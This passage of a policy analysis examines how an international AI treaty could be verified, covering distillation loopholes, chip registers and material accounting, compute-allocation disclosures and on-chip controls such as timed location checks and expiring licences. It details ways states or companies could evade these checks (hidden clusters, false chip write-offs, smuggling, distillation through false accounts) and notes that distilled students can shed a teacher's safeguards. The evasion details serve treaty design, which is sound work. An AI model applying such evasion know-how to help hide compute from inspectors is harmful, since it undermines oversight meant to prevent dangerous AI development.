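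Distillation also requires a teacher model to exist first. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, therefore argues that slowing American companies would not hand the lead to China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from and would slow down too. How much they would slow depends on how much they rely on distillation. A US official told Reuters that it is the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. A pause in the United States would hold back both countries if the official is right, but if the other two are right, Chinese companies would keep improving and the American lead would shrink.

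That dispute matters less under a treaty that binds both countries. The treaty would stop the training of new teachers above 10^24 FLOP. Students could then catch up with the best existing models but would struggle to pass them by copying alone. Catching up still matters for anyone trying to limit who can use a dangerous ability. The largest open-weight models don't fit on an undeclared cluster, but a 32-billion-parameter student takes up 16 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight and fits on a gaming card. Anthropic found that a student can pick up abilities useful in biology or hacking from exchanges that contain little about either subject, and that the teacher's safeguards don't carry over.

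One way past the ceiling set by existing teachers is to let a model reason at great length, keep only the answers that pass a program's check, and train the same model to produce them more directly. The model then learns from better answers than it would normally give. The MIRI draft doesn't limit the inference this takes. At the output per chip assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s running a V3-sized model would write about 16 trillion tokens a day, more than all of V3's pre-training text. The developer could keep the best 2%, about 320 billion tokens, and train on them for about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the ban. This works best in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Nobody has measured how far repeated rounds would go.

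### Counting the teacher, the data or the access

To close these gaps, drafters could start with the teacher's compute. Pistillo and Villalobos propose regulating a student whenever its teacher exceeded the threshold, however small the student's own run. They were writing about domestic laws, and they worried about a developer that trains a large teacher, never releases it and sells only a student below the threshold. A treaty with inspectors in the data centres would already catch the teacher's training run. Their rule would be far too broad for the MIRI draft, because so many existing models exceed 10^24 FLOP and almost any new collection of web text contains some of their answers. A workable version would need to specify how much of a student's training data may come from a large teacher, and inspectors would need a way to recognise that data.

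Pistillo and Villalobos alternatively suggest lowering the threshold for student models, on the assumption that distillation reduces the compute needed by up to ten times. The MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP would then become 10^23 for a student trained from scratch, the same as the draft's limit on post-training. This rule would be simpler to apply, since inspectors would only have to establish that a developer used distillation. It wouldn't affect DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, whose run used about one-sixtieth of the lower limit.

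The second possibility is to count the compute that produced the data. The EU's AI Act comes close to this by including synthetic data in its cumulative total, although it doesn't mention distillation. For DeepSeek's student, this would raise the total from 1.6 × 10^21 to 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP, which wouldn't change how the limits apply to it. For the data centre that generates 16 trillion tokens and keeps 2%, it would add 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and that alone would put the project above the MIRI draft's strictest limit. Counting generation therefore suits the case that poses the greatest risk of pushing abilities beyond those of existing models, and it applies to declared buildings that inspectors can enter.

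Counting the compute a teacher model uses to generate training data toward the student's limit works poorly when the teacher belongs to someone else. The customer knows what it used the tokens for, but it can't calculate the compute behind them without knowing the size of the closed model that produced them. The seller has the model's size and the token count but doesn't know how the customer used the tokens. A treaty would therefore need both to report, and a customer that gets its tokens through 5,000 false accounts won't do so.

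That leaves access to outputs, which companies are already restricting. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Wallstreetcn adds that the company bans some accounts within two hours of an attack and has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, describes a similar mix of model training, detection and enforcement. The Business Times partly attributes GLM-5.5's delay to such defences, which suggests that they have had some effect.

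Even so, a 99% cut to a campaign of Alibaba's size would leave 1.5 million exchanges, almost twice as many as the examples DeepSeek used to train its student models. Distillers can also switch to other models. Anthropic watched Zhipu staff give up on Claude Fable, which had stronger safeguards against hacking, and move to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because those were easier targets. A treaty could help by requiring every seller of a powerful model to identify its customers, which would remove the commercial advantage of being lax. But China would have to agree, and its commerce ministry sees the American complaints as an attempt to monopolise computing power and data.

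Restrictions on access also apply only to closed models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight teacher gets its full reasoning and all its token probabilities, and has no account that the developer could ban. An operator with two undeclared servers could run Amazon's Ergo for a few weeks, save the answers and train a student on them without reporting a run or buying any tokens.

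## Do declarations of chip clusters still work, and what do they reveal?

Arms control treaties usually start with each state declaring what it has. Inspectors then compare the declaration with what they find. This suited warships and warheads, which were themselves the danger. It suits chips less well, because the same chip can train a forbidden model and answer customers' questions on the same day.

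### Ships, warheads and plutonium

In the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, five naval powers listed their largest warships with their tonnage, named the ones they had to scrap, and promised to notify one another of replacements. Under START I, signed in 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their strategic weapons in a classified agreement, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. Scher and colleagues cite all three treaties as precedents, but point out that a precedent shows only that states can adopt a mechanism, not that it will work for AI.

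The closest model for chip declarations is the accounting system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Each state keeps records of its own nuclear material, and the agency checks them. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) calls accounting the fundamental safeguard, complemented by containment and surveillance measures such as seals and cameras.

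At the end of each period, the operator calculates the "material unaccounted for", or MUF. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the formula:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the stock physically present at the end. Suppose a data centre starts with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and sends away 400. If inspectors then count 11,576 chips,

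MUF = (10,000 + 2,000 − 400) − 11,576 = 24

Twenty-four missing H100s would be enough for a covered cluster under the MIRI draft.

This method suits chips better than plutonium. A plant that processes nuclear material in bulk has to measure it, so the US Department of Energy expects some imbalance from measurement error alone. For countable items, the imbalance should be exactly zero, and any difference needs investigating. When a result is ambiguous, the IAEA often has a facility retake its inventory, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes is slow and costly. Recounting chips in racks should be easier.

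The same sum can't detect secret copies of model weights, because it assumes that whatever leaves a building reduces the stock inside, and copying a file leaves the original in place. A developer with one registered copy of a model ends the year with a balance of (1 + 0 − 0) − 1 = 0, and would have the same balance if an employee had secretly made a thousand copies. Recounting doesn't help either, because nobody knows where the other copies are. Of the nuclear system's methods, only containment and surveillance can be applied to weights, as in Plan A's guarded buildings.

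### What Article V requires

The MIRI draft gives a state 120 days both to register its covered clusters and to move them into declared facilities. The register lists each cluster's location, its chips and how those chips are connected. The state updates it every 90 days.

Owners keep their chips, and sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could generally stay where they are once they have monitoring equipment. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would move to shared facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors should be able to reach any site within about 12 hours from an international airport. A state may not spread its chips across so many sites that monitoring becomes impractical.

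Other clauses track additions and removals (X and Y in the balance). A state must give 14 days' notice before moving chips, even within its own borders. The Coalition Technical Body must approve the move, and inspectors may watch it. Broken chips count as working ones until that body certifies their destruction. Without this rule, an owner could report working chips as broken and take them elsewhere. At a site with 100,000 chips, falsely writing off 1% a year would supply a hidden cluster with 1,000 chips a year.

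Gathering the chips in known places also makes them easier to disable if a state attempts a breakout, meaning a rush to gain a forbidden capability before others can stop it. Scher and colleagues count this as a deterrent. A government may see the register it has to file as a list of targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they exchanged missile coordinates under START I.

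No international body can demand such a register today, so Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, rates hardware inventories as having low feasibility for now. Krawec is more hopeful about a public database of company announcements, shipping data and research papers, which researchers could build without anyone's permission. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with the authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. The staged version of the MIRI plan similarly starts with limited declarations and moves on to yearly confidential exchanges of data-centre locations and capacities.

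### Finding the chips that nobody declares

A material balance needs an accurate opening count, and the count for chips is uncertain. *How to Catch a GPU* starts from Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to a company, but had identified the buildings housing only 15% of the total. Most of the remaining 4.5 million probably have ordinary owners too. The paper's rough guess is that about a million chips are really unaccounted for. If each were equivalent to an H100, they could fill 62,500 clusters of sixteen.

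Accounting errors can be just as large. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the organisation found it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its category for "other" owners, which had inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Two weeks later it added estimates of Nvidia chips smuggled into China, which Scher and colleagues put at between 100,000 and a million H100s. Governments could do better than outside researchers because they can demand sales records. But even if they found 98.5% of existing chips, as Plan A assumes, about 300,000 would be missing.

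Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters. The table compares their target dates with how long a cluster of each size would take to complete a forbidden run, on MIRI's usual assumptions. The last column draws mainly on *How to Catch a GPU*.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP (training ban) | Time to 10^23 FLOP (post-training ban) | Target for registration | What an observer outside could see |
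|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 17 minutes | Day 1 | A very large site drawing about 100 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 hours | Day 1 | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 28 hours | Day 10 | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 4 months | 12 days | Day 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 2 years | 73 days | Year 2 | Nothing distinctive |

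For clusters of up to 10,000 chips, the targets fall just before a run of 10^24 FLOP could finish. The largest sites could finish sooner, but intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. The schedule is much too slow for post-training. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete eight runs of 10^23 FLOP before its target date, and any cluster could start running an existing model immediately. The target for the smallest clusters also conflicts with Article V, which requires every covered cluster to be on the register within 120 days, a deadline that a state acting in good faith could miss.

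Satellites can reliably find sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly because their cooling equipment stands out. A site of that size needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, and 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. The researcher Joshua Clymer built an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Satellites can also observe a state without its permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates such methods from those that work only when a state grants access.

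Small clusters are hard to pick out in electricity records, as they are in satellite images. A cluster of 100 chips draws about as much power as a mid-sized commercial customer, and the United States has millions of those. Somewhere between 100 and 1,000 chips, investigators therefore have to rely mostly on people and paperwork. Scher and colleagues suggest buying chips from owners who come forward, monitoring the black market and repair shops, and running undercover sales. Police can do these things at home, but undercover operations in another country would violate its sovereignty.

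A state that tries hard might hide a much larger site. *How to Catch a GPU* can't rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, studied whether a state could put 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. They found that power and cooling would be manageable and that thermal imaging would probably miss the heat. Repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, and technicians often have to fix network faults by hand. Construction would also require submarine-like pressure vessels and one of perhaps 20 to 30 suitable cable-laying ships, which other states could track. Teague and colleagues conclude that underground sites, or sites disguised as factories, are more likely.

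Negotiators of earlier treaties sometimes left out activities they couldn't detect. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 allowed underground nuclear tests for this reason. The MIRI draft instead sets its limit at sixteen chips, far below the smallest cluster foreign observers can detect, and relies on each state to police the clusters in between.

### What a chip count leaves out

Even a complete register shows only how much computing a state could do. This is quite informative about a small owner, because a country with 1,000 H100s would need about three years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, whatever its intentions. But it reveals little about how a large owner uses its chips. A site with 100,000 H100s could complete about 770 training runs of 10^24 FLOP between two quarterly updates, or spend the whole time answering customers' queries, with the same register entry either way. The listed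 connections between chips hint at their use, because pre-training needs a fast network, but operators can use a well-connected cluster for inference too.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies also declare what they use their chips for. Each company would regularly report how much of its compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers. To check these figures, outside auditors would have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company isn't using any others.

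Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI development needs both checks, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that the auditors don't know about. Suppose a rule made companies wait some months before using a new model internally. Auditors would have to know that none of a company's chips was running that model, so they would need something like Article V to learn which chips exist. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for checking what chips do, does not cover unknown data centres. Its author calls them a very important problem and expects the solutions to be more political than technical.

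Lifland wants limits on research compute as well as on training runs. If a rule delayed only the runs, researchers would keep finding better methods. Progress could then jump when the runs resumed, and rivals might steal the unused methods before then. Earlier estimates of algorithmic progress, between threefold and sixfold a year, suggest that a long delay could lead to a large jump.

Under the disclosure scheme in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a company would log every job on its chips, including the chip type, hours used and user. Depending on the job, it would also record the model, code or data involved and whether the output feeds into training. Staff and AI classifiers would sort the jobs into categories. The company would then convert different chips to a common unit and publish each category's share of computing power, perhaps every two weeks.

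Sorting research projects is the hardest step. Dean and Larsen count any research that makes models more capable as "capabilities" research, even if it also makes them safer. They admit that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline. Each disclosure would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company classed as something else, so that outsiders could judge how it drew the line.

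Anthropic already discloses some information about how it uses its compute. Its 26 October filing for a stock-market listing breaks down a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. According to Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, most of the money went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. The company has also published its compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and it plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor such figures from inside the company. Their access will matter because, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board warned in 2025, self-reporting doesn't replace external verification.

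A split between research and customers doesn't show how much of the research makes models more capable. The filing also doesn't fully show where the computing power comes from. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complained on 3 November that the company hadn't said how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft individually, or filed its computing contracts with them. They were writing about investors, but an auditor looking for undisclosed chips would want the same figures and contracts.

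### Moving compute from research to customers

Dean and Larsen would use the disclosures to slow AI development without switching chips off. Companies would cap the share of compute that goes to capabilities research and use the rest for other things, mainly serving customers. The proposal gives an example:

| Use | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer answers that later feed into training | 2% | 1% |
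| Serving customers, other than those answers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Including the customer answers lowers the capabilities total from 66% to 20%. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) say a stricter cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay by roughly a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own development. They think a year most likely isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up Plan A or MIRI's agreement. They published quickly and aren't very confident in any single detail.

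A percentage cap on capabilities compute allows more of it as a company buys more chips. Lowering the share from 66% to 15% is a 4.4-fold cut. If the company's total compute grew 2.6-fold a year, the recent worldwide rate, its capabilities compute would return to the old amount in about a year and a half. A longer slowdown would require lowering the cap repeatedly or limiting total compute.

The audits also have a margin of error. Dean and Larsen say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong incentives to cheat. They worry most about companies that use outside computing power or label capabilities research as something else. They think auditors could use additional measures to limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. If this means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%. This may be good enough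 for competitors who want to know that everyone has slowed down, since 21% is far below 66%.

It isn't good enough for a treaty with an absolute limit. Six per cent of 100,000 H100s is 6,000 chips, which could perform about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, almost 190 times the threshold for MIRI's ban. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* likewise expects that checking only aggregates, such as the split between training and inference, won't be enough. States that suspect each other of cheating would need to check individual jobs, which would require technical ways to confirm what a chip was running.

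### What the declarations show at each phase

The next table shows how much of a two-week disclosure various jobs would take up for a company with 100,000 H100s. The reinforcement-learning row uses DeepSeek's reported chip-hours, and the other rows use MIRI's assumptions about speed.

| Job | Time on all 100,000 chips | Share of two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 10^26 FLOP | 12 days | 84% |
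| Pre-training, 10^24 FLOP | 3 hours | 0.8% |
| Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 1 hour | 0.3% |
| Post-training, 10^23 FLOP | 17 minutes | 0.08% |
| Training DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student | 16 seconds | 0.001% |

A frontier pre-training run completed within two weeks is far too large to pass as an auditing error. Spread over a year, it would take about 3% of the company's compute and could fit within the 6% auditing error. A run at MIRI's limit would fit easily over either period. The chip register is the more useful declaration for pre-training because it exposes large clusters to inspection and leaves a violator with only small or well-hidden ones. Inspectors at declared sites can then compare activity with the advance reports that the draft requires for training runs.

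Post-training runs and distillation hardly affect the published percentages, but they would appear in the underlying log. The sample log on the proposal's website includes a training job of 96,000 chip-hours, about as large as R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. Treaty inspectors would therefore need to see the log itself, but it also records a company's code and datasets, which the company would be reluctant to show inspectors from a rival country.

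When a company distils its own model, the log can link the teacher's answers to the student's training because it records which outputs are used for training. The log can't provide this link when the student belongs to someone else. For example, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would have counted as serving customers in Anthropic's disclosure.

Allocation disclosures add the most information about inference inside a company. A developer may run many copies of its best model to write code and plan experiments, and neither the chip register nor MIRI's limits on training would reveal how many. Dean and Larsen count this inference as capabilities research when it is used for that purpose, and they would log which research jobs each AI agent starts. Two companies could still get around a cap by buying each other's services, since each would report the compute as serving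 a customer even though the other company was using it for research. Lifland acknowledges this problem and says auditors would have to make sure that a company isn't doing its research with another company's models.

For public inference, the disclosures show how much compute a company devotes to customers, but not what the customers do with it. Some customers pay for a service that keeps no record of their conversations, so the log would have no transcripts of these for auditors to read. The cap would also increase public inference from 19% to 51% of compute in the example, leaving more capacity for harms that depend on running a model at scale. Someone who runs downloaded weights on two servers of their own would have nothing to declare under either scheme.

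## Which safeguards can be built into chips and their supply chain?

To register existing chips, a state must first find hardware that already has owners, some of whom may be hiding it. New chips would be easier to track because inspectors could follow them from the factory. Manufacturers could also build in functions that prove a chip's location, count its operations or shut it down. Arms control offers good models for monitoring factories but few for building controls into the product itself.

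### Missile factories and nuclear suppliers

The United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres in the 1987 INF Treaty. For thirteen years, inspectors could continuously watch the gates of designated factories that had made them. According to Scher and colleagues, the inspectors could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile, but could not enter the factory. Such checks would miss chips, because a bare H100 processor fits in the palm of a hand and its exterior doesn't reveal what it can do. Inspectors would therefore have to count chips inside the factory.

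The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars its members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment designed to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards will cover the material. A supplier keeps some influence after selling a reactor because the reactor regularly needs fresh fuel. Chips need only electricity and occasional repairs, so they keep working for years after the supplier stops deliveries.

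### From fabrication to installation

Article VI of the MIRI draft contains a similar bargain. AI chip sales to members carry a presumption of approval because the chips will be monitored, while sales to non-members carry a presumption of denial. Non-members could still rent computing power in a member's monitored data centres.

Inspectors would follow the processors and their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly, and then track each chip until its owner installs it in a declared cluster. A factory they can't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Covering several stages lets inspectors check one against another. For example, each H100 uses five stacks of HBM, so if memory makers delivered 50,000 stacks and a packaging plant reported 9,000 chips, inspectors would ask to see the other 5,000 stacks, some of which might be defective.

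Few companies work at each stage of the AI chip supply chain. Nvidia dominates design, TSMC dominates fabrication and ASML dominates lithography, while two or three companies supply most high-bandwidth memory. TSMC makes most AI chips on versions of one process, which probably only two or three of its plants can run. Inspectors could largely ignore phone chips, since AI chips are easy to recognise by their large memory and matrix-multiplication circuits. Taiwan would have to take part, and Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement, much as it follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without being a member.

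Small leaks would still matter. The world's stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents has grown 2.6-fold in a year, which implies annual production of roughly 12 million. If 0.1% of that production leaked, someone could collect 12,000 chips in a year, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months.

American export controls have leaked far more than that. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Chips often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, and each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. Inspecting the buyer doesn't always help. Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes an indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men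 sent servers to China illegally and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial numbers. Inspectors would therefore need to test the equipment as well as read its labels, and track it from the factory to the data centre.

Article VI also lets the Executive Council limit annual production, so that no state can stockpile chips for a breakout. If chips last five years, producing 4 million H100-equivalents a year, a third of estimated current output, would keep a stock of 20 million steady. Because the draft already bans large training runs, the limit would mainly reduce how much inference a state could run.

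The rules for manufacturing equipment are stricter than those for chips because a factory can supply new chips long after its owner leaves the agreement, whereas a chip adds to a country's computing power for a few years. Every sale of equipment, even between members, needs a consensus of the Executive Council, which weighs the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or withdraw from the agreement. The United States and China are the council's founding members, so each could block new machines for the other's factories, which both governments may find hard to accept.

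### Chinese production

China is trying to build a supply chain that doesn't depend on foreign equipment or chips. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found that American sales of H200 chips help Chinese developers in the short term but don't appear to have changed this policy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites one author who puts Chinese manufacturing generations behind in areas such as advanced lithography and another who reports that Chinese chips are approaching recent Western designs. Both can be true because Chinese companies have also had chips made in foreign factories. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Huawei allegedly obtained over 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies.

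American lawmakers want to slow China's progress with the Match Act, a pending bill that would press allies to limit both the sale of advanced chipmaking machines to China and their maintenance there (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). Restricting maintenance could give suppliers influence similar to what nuclear suppliers have through fuel. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own development.

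If China joined the agreement, Article VI would cover its factories like any others. More Chinese production would mean more factories to inspect, but it would matter most if China withdrew, because other states could no longer cut off its chip supply. They would have to rely on chips that need permission to keep working.

### Location checks

The simplest on-chip mechanism proves roughly where a chip is. A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light,

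distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres of the server, because the signal has to travel both ways. If smugglers had moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds. They could delay a reply but not speed it up, so to fake the location they would have to extract the chip's key and install it in a device near the server. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes this method as harder to fool than GPS but less precise.

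Timed checks are also cheap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Researchers at Georgetown University's CSET compared five categories of method and concluded that only timed checks and physical inspections were good enough to use. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner that in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed checks did. The checks can't track a chip in a crate or a warehouse, because the chip has to be switched on and connected to reply.

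Location checks work better for export controls than for a treaty. Export officers need to know which country a chip is in, but enforcing the MIRI draft requires knowing which building it is in. A check that places chips only to within 300 kilometres can't show whether twenty H100s are in twenty separate offices or in one undeclared cluster, which the draft would forbid. Location checks also don't distinguish pre-training from inference, so they help control both only by making it harder to gather chips in secret.

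### Signed usage reports

A chip could also keep a tamper-resistant record of its work. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power use and traffic between chips. It also has a secret key fixed at manufacture, and it checks that its internal software (firmware) is validly signed. The chip would read its counters at set intervals, sign the totals and send them to an inspector, who would add up the totals from all the chips at a site.

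*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers the existing counters the cheapest but weakest option, because engineers designed them to find faults and because firmware can access them. A stronger design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. If someone breaks the seal, the processor erases its keys and can permanently disable the chip. Nobody has published how much this design would slow the chip.

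Operation counts are most informative about large training runs. If a site's total is below 10^24 FLOP, it can't have done a run of that size on its own. A large data centre will pass that total in hours whatever its workload, so its count has to be interpreted alongside other evidence. The count is more informative for two servers with sixteen H100s between them. Training continuously under MIRI's assumptions, they would report about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. If they instead spent the year generating answers with DeepSeek-V3 at 30,000 tokens per second, they would report about 7 × 10^22. A series of small, unreported training runs would therefore stand out, unless the owner could plausibly claim that the servers had been processing long documents, which uses the arithmetic units more fully than generating answers does.

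A count of computation doesn't identify the model or what it was used for. Distillation would look like a small amount of inference followed by a small amount of training, and one harmful conversation would be too small to notice in the total.

### Licences that expire

An operating licence permits a chip to do a certain amount of work. In a design by James Petrie, thousands of small security blocks on the chip each hold an allowance that falls as the chip computes. To renew it, a block generates a random number, and the licensing authority signs a message containing that number. The block checks the signature against a public key built into the chip and tops up its allowance. Because each number is new, the owner can't reuse an old licence. When the allowance runs out, each block disables the circuit it controls and the chip stops working properly. Ten thousand blocks would take up less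 than 1% of an H100.

A licence can restrict every phase because it controls the chip itself. If a country leaves the treaty or someone moves chips to a hidden site, the authority can refuse to renew the licence. Pre-training, fine-tuning and inference would then stop on those chips, but copies of a model on chips that don't need a licence would keep running.

The licence renewal period determines how much computing a state could do after breaking with the treaty. A hundred thousand H100s could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP on a one-week licence, close to the estimate for GPT-5's training run. A two-week licence would allow more than 10^26 FLOP. One-day licences would keep the total under 10^25 FLOP, but a short failure at the licensing authority could then shut down AI services at hospitals and banks.

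Some versions would slow an unlicensed chip instead of stopping it. The think tank RAND has described a scheme, similar to Intel's "On Demand" service for unlocking paid features, in which the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. This would strongly limit training, since sixteen H100s at 1% would take two years to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval. But if those chips could normally generate 30,000 tokens per second with DeepSeek-V3, they would still generate 300, enough for fifteen conversations at once. At that rate, the 10 million tokens of guidance in the earlier pathogen example would take about nine hours. A treaty meant to prevent harms of that kind would need licences that stop the chip completely.

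### Limits on connections

Another proposal is to let chips communicate at full speed only within a fixed group, or "pod". One version, prompted by a question from the US Commerce Department, would keep traffic with any chip outside the pod below 1 gigabyte per second.

Limiting bandwidth between pods of chips to 1 gigabyte per second is meant to slow the exchange of gradients in conventional training. The 810-gigabyte exchange for Llama 3.1-405B would take 13.5 minutes instead of 16 seconds. Inference would be largely unaffected if the model fits in one pod, because only text would have to leave the pod, and 30,000 tokens per second come to a small fraction of a megabyte. The teacher's side of distillation would be largely unaffected for the same reason. In reinforcement learning, the pod training the model would need 11 minutes to send DeepSeek-V3's 8-bit weights to a pod generating outputs,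 which would slow a run but not stop it.

Pod size is hard to set because a pod must be large enough to hold the biggest permitted model, and a pod that large is also useful for training. For example, a pod of thirty-two H100s would hold Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits per weight, but it could also complete a post-training run of 10^23 FLOP in about five weeks without sending anything outside the pod.

Low-communication training weakens the limit further. With the methods used for Covenant-72B, a group of chips would compress the 810 gigabytes to about 5.5 gigabytes and send them once every 30 steps, and each transfer would take a few seconds. Connection limits therefore make large pre-training less efficient but no longer prevent it. Scher and colleagues based their version of the limit on 2025 algorithms, and their draft also allows limits on memory bandwidth, speed and number formats. Inspectors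 could apply connection limits to existing chips at declared sites by requiring slower network cables, but they would have to keep checking that nobody had put the faster ones back.

### What is ready in late 2026

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated the mechanisms in April 2026. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no basic research, and one that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype.

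| Mechanism | Phases it can affect | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks in software | None directly; makes secret clusters harder to supply | Near-term |
| Usage reports from on-chip meters | Mainly large training runs | Requires R&D |
| Licences and off-switches | All, on the licensed chips | Requires R&D; remote switch-off is politically speculative |
| Connection limits built into chips | Mainly large pre-training | Speculative |
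| Connection limits in site equipment | Mainly large pre-training | Near-term |

Scher and colleagues base their timeline for the stronger mechanisms on a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and colleagues. The report estimated that mechanisms able to withstand states that cheat but fear being caught would take two to five years to develop, while weaker ones might take only months. As of November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress, so they assumed development would still take two to five years. Aarne and colleagues thought new chips might take another four years to spread, but Scher and colleagues expect that engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were. If serious work had begun in November 2025, most chips would have robust controls between late 2028 and 2034.

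Companies and lawmakers have since made progress mainly on verifying where chips are. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that developers have demonstrated timed checks on H100s, and Avellar and Grunewald believe that regulators could start using them within about a year. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia wouldn't say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Customers run the tool for their own benefit, and it falls far short of giving an inspector evidence that the customer can't alter.

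Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to secure advanced chips with a mechanism for detecting diversion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gives the government a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The government could choose timed checks or accept "periodic" site audits instead. Rehman objects that predictable audits give smugglers time to move hardware, which is a fair criticism given the Super Micro case. In November, Republicans hoped to attach new export restrictions to the annual defence bill.

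The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could implement them. Newsroom America reported his comments from an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster's account fits the H100 demonstrations, and technical infeasibility now looks like a weak argument against location checks. The bill doesn't require meters, expiring licences or connection limits.

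### The chips already in use

About 20 million H100-equivalents are already in use without these controls. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on how many uncontrolled chips exist, not on their share of the total. If capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, today's chips would make up only about 2% of the total after four years, but 10,000 old H100s could still complete the same training runs they can today.

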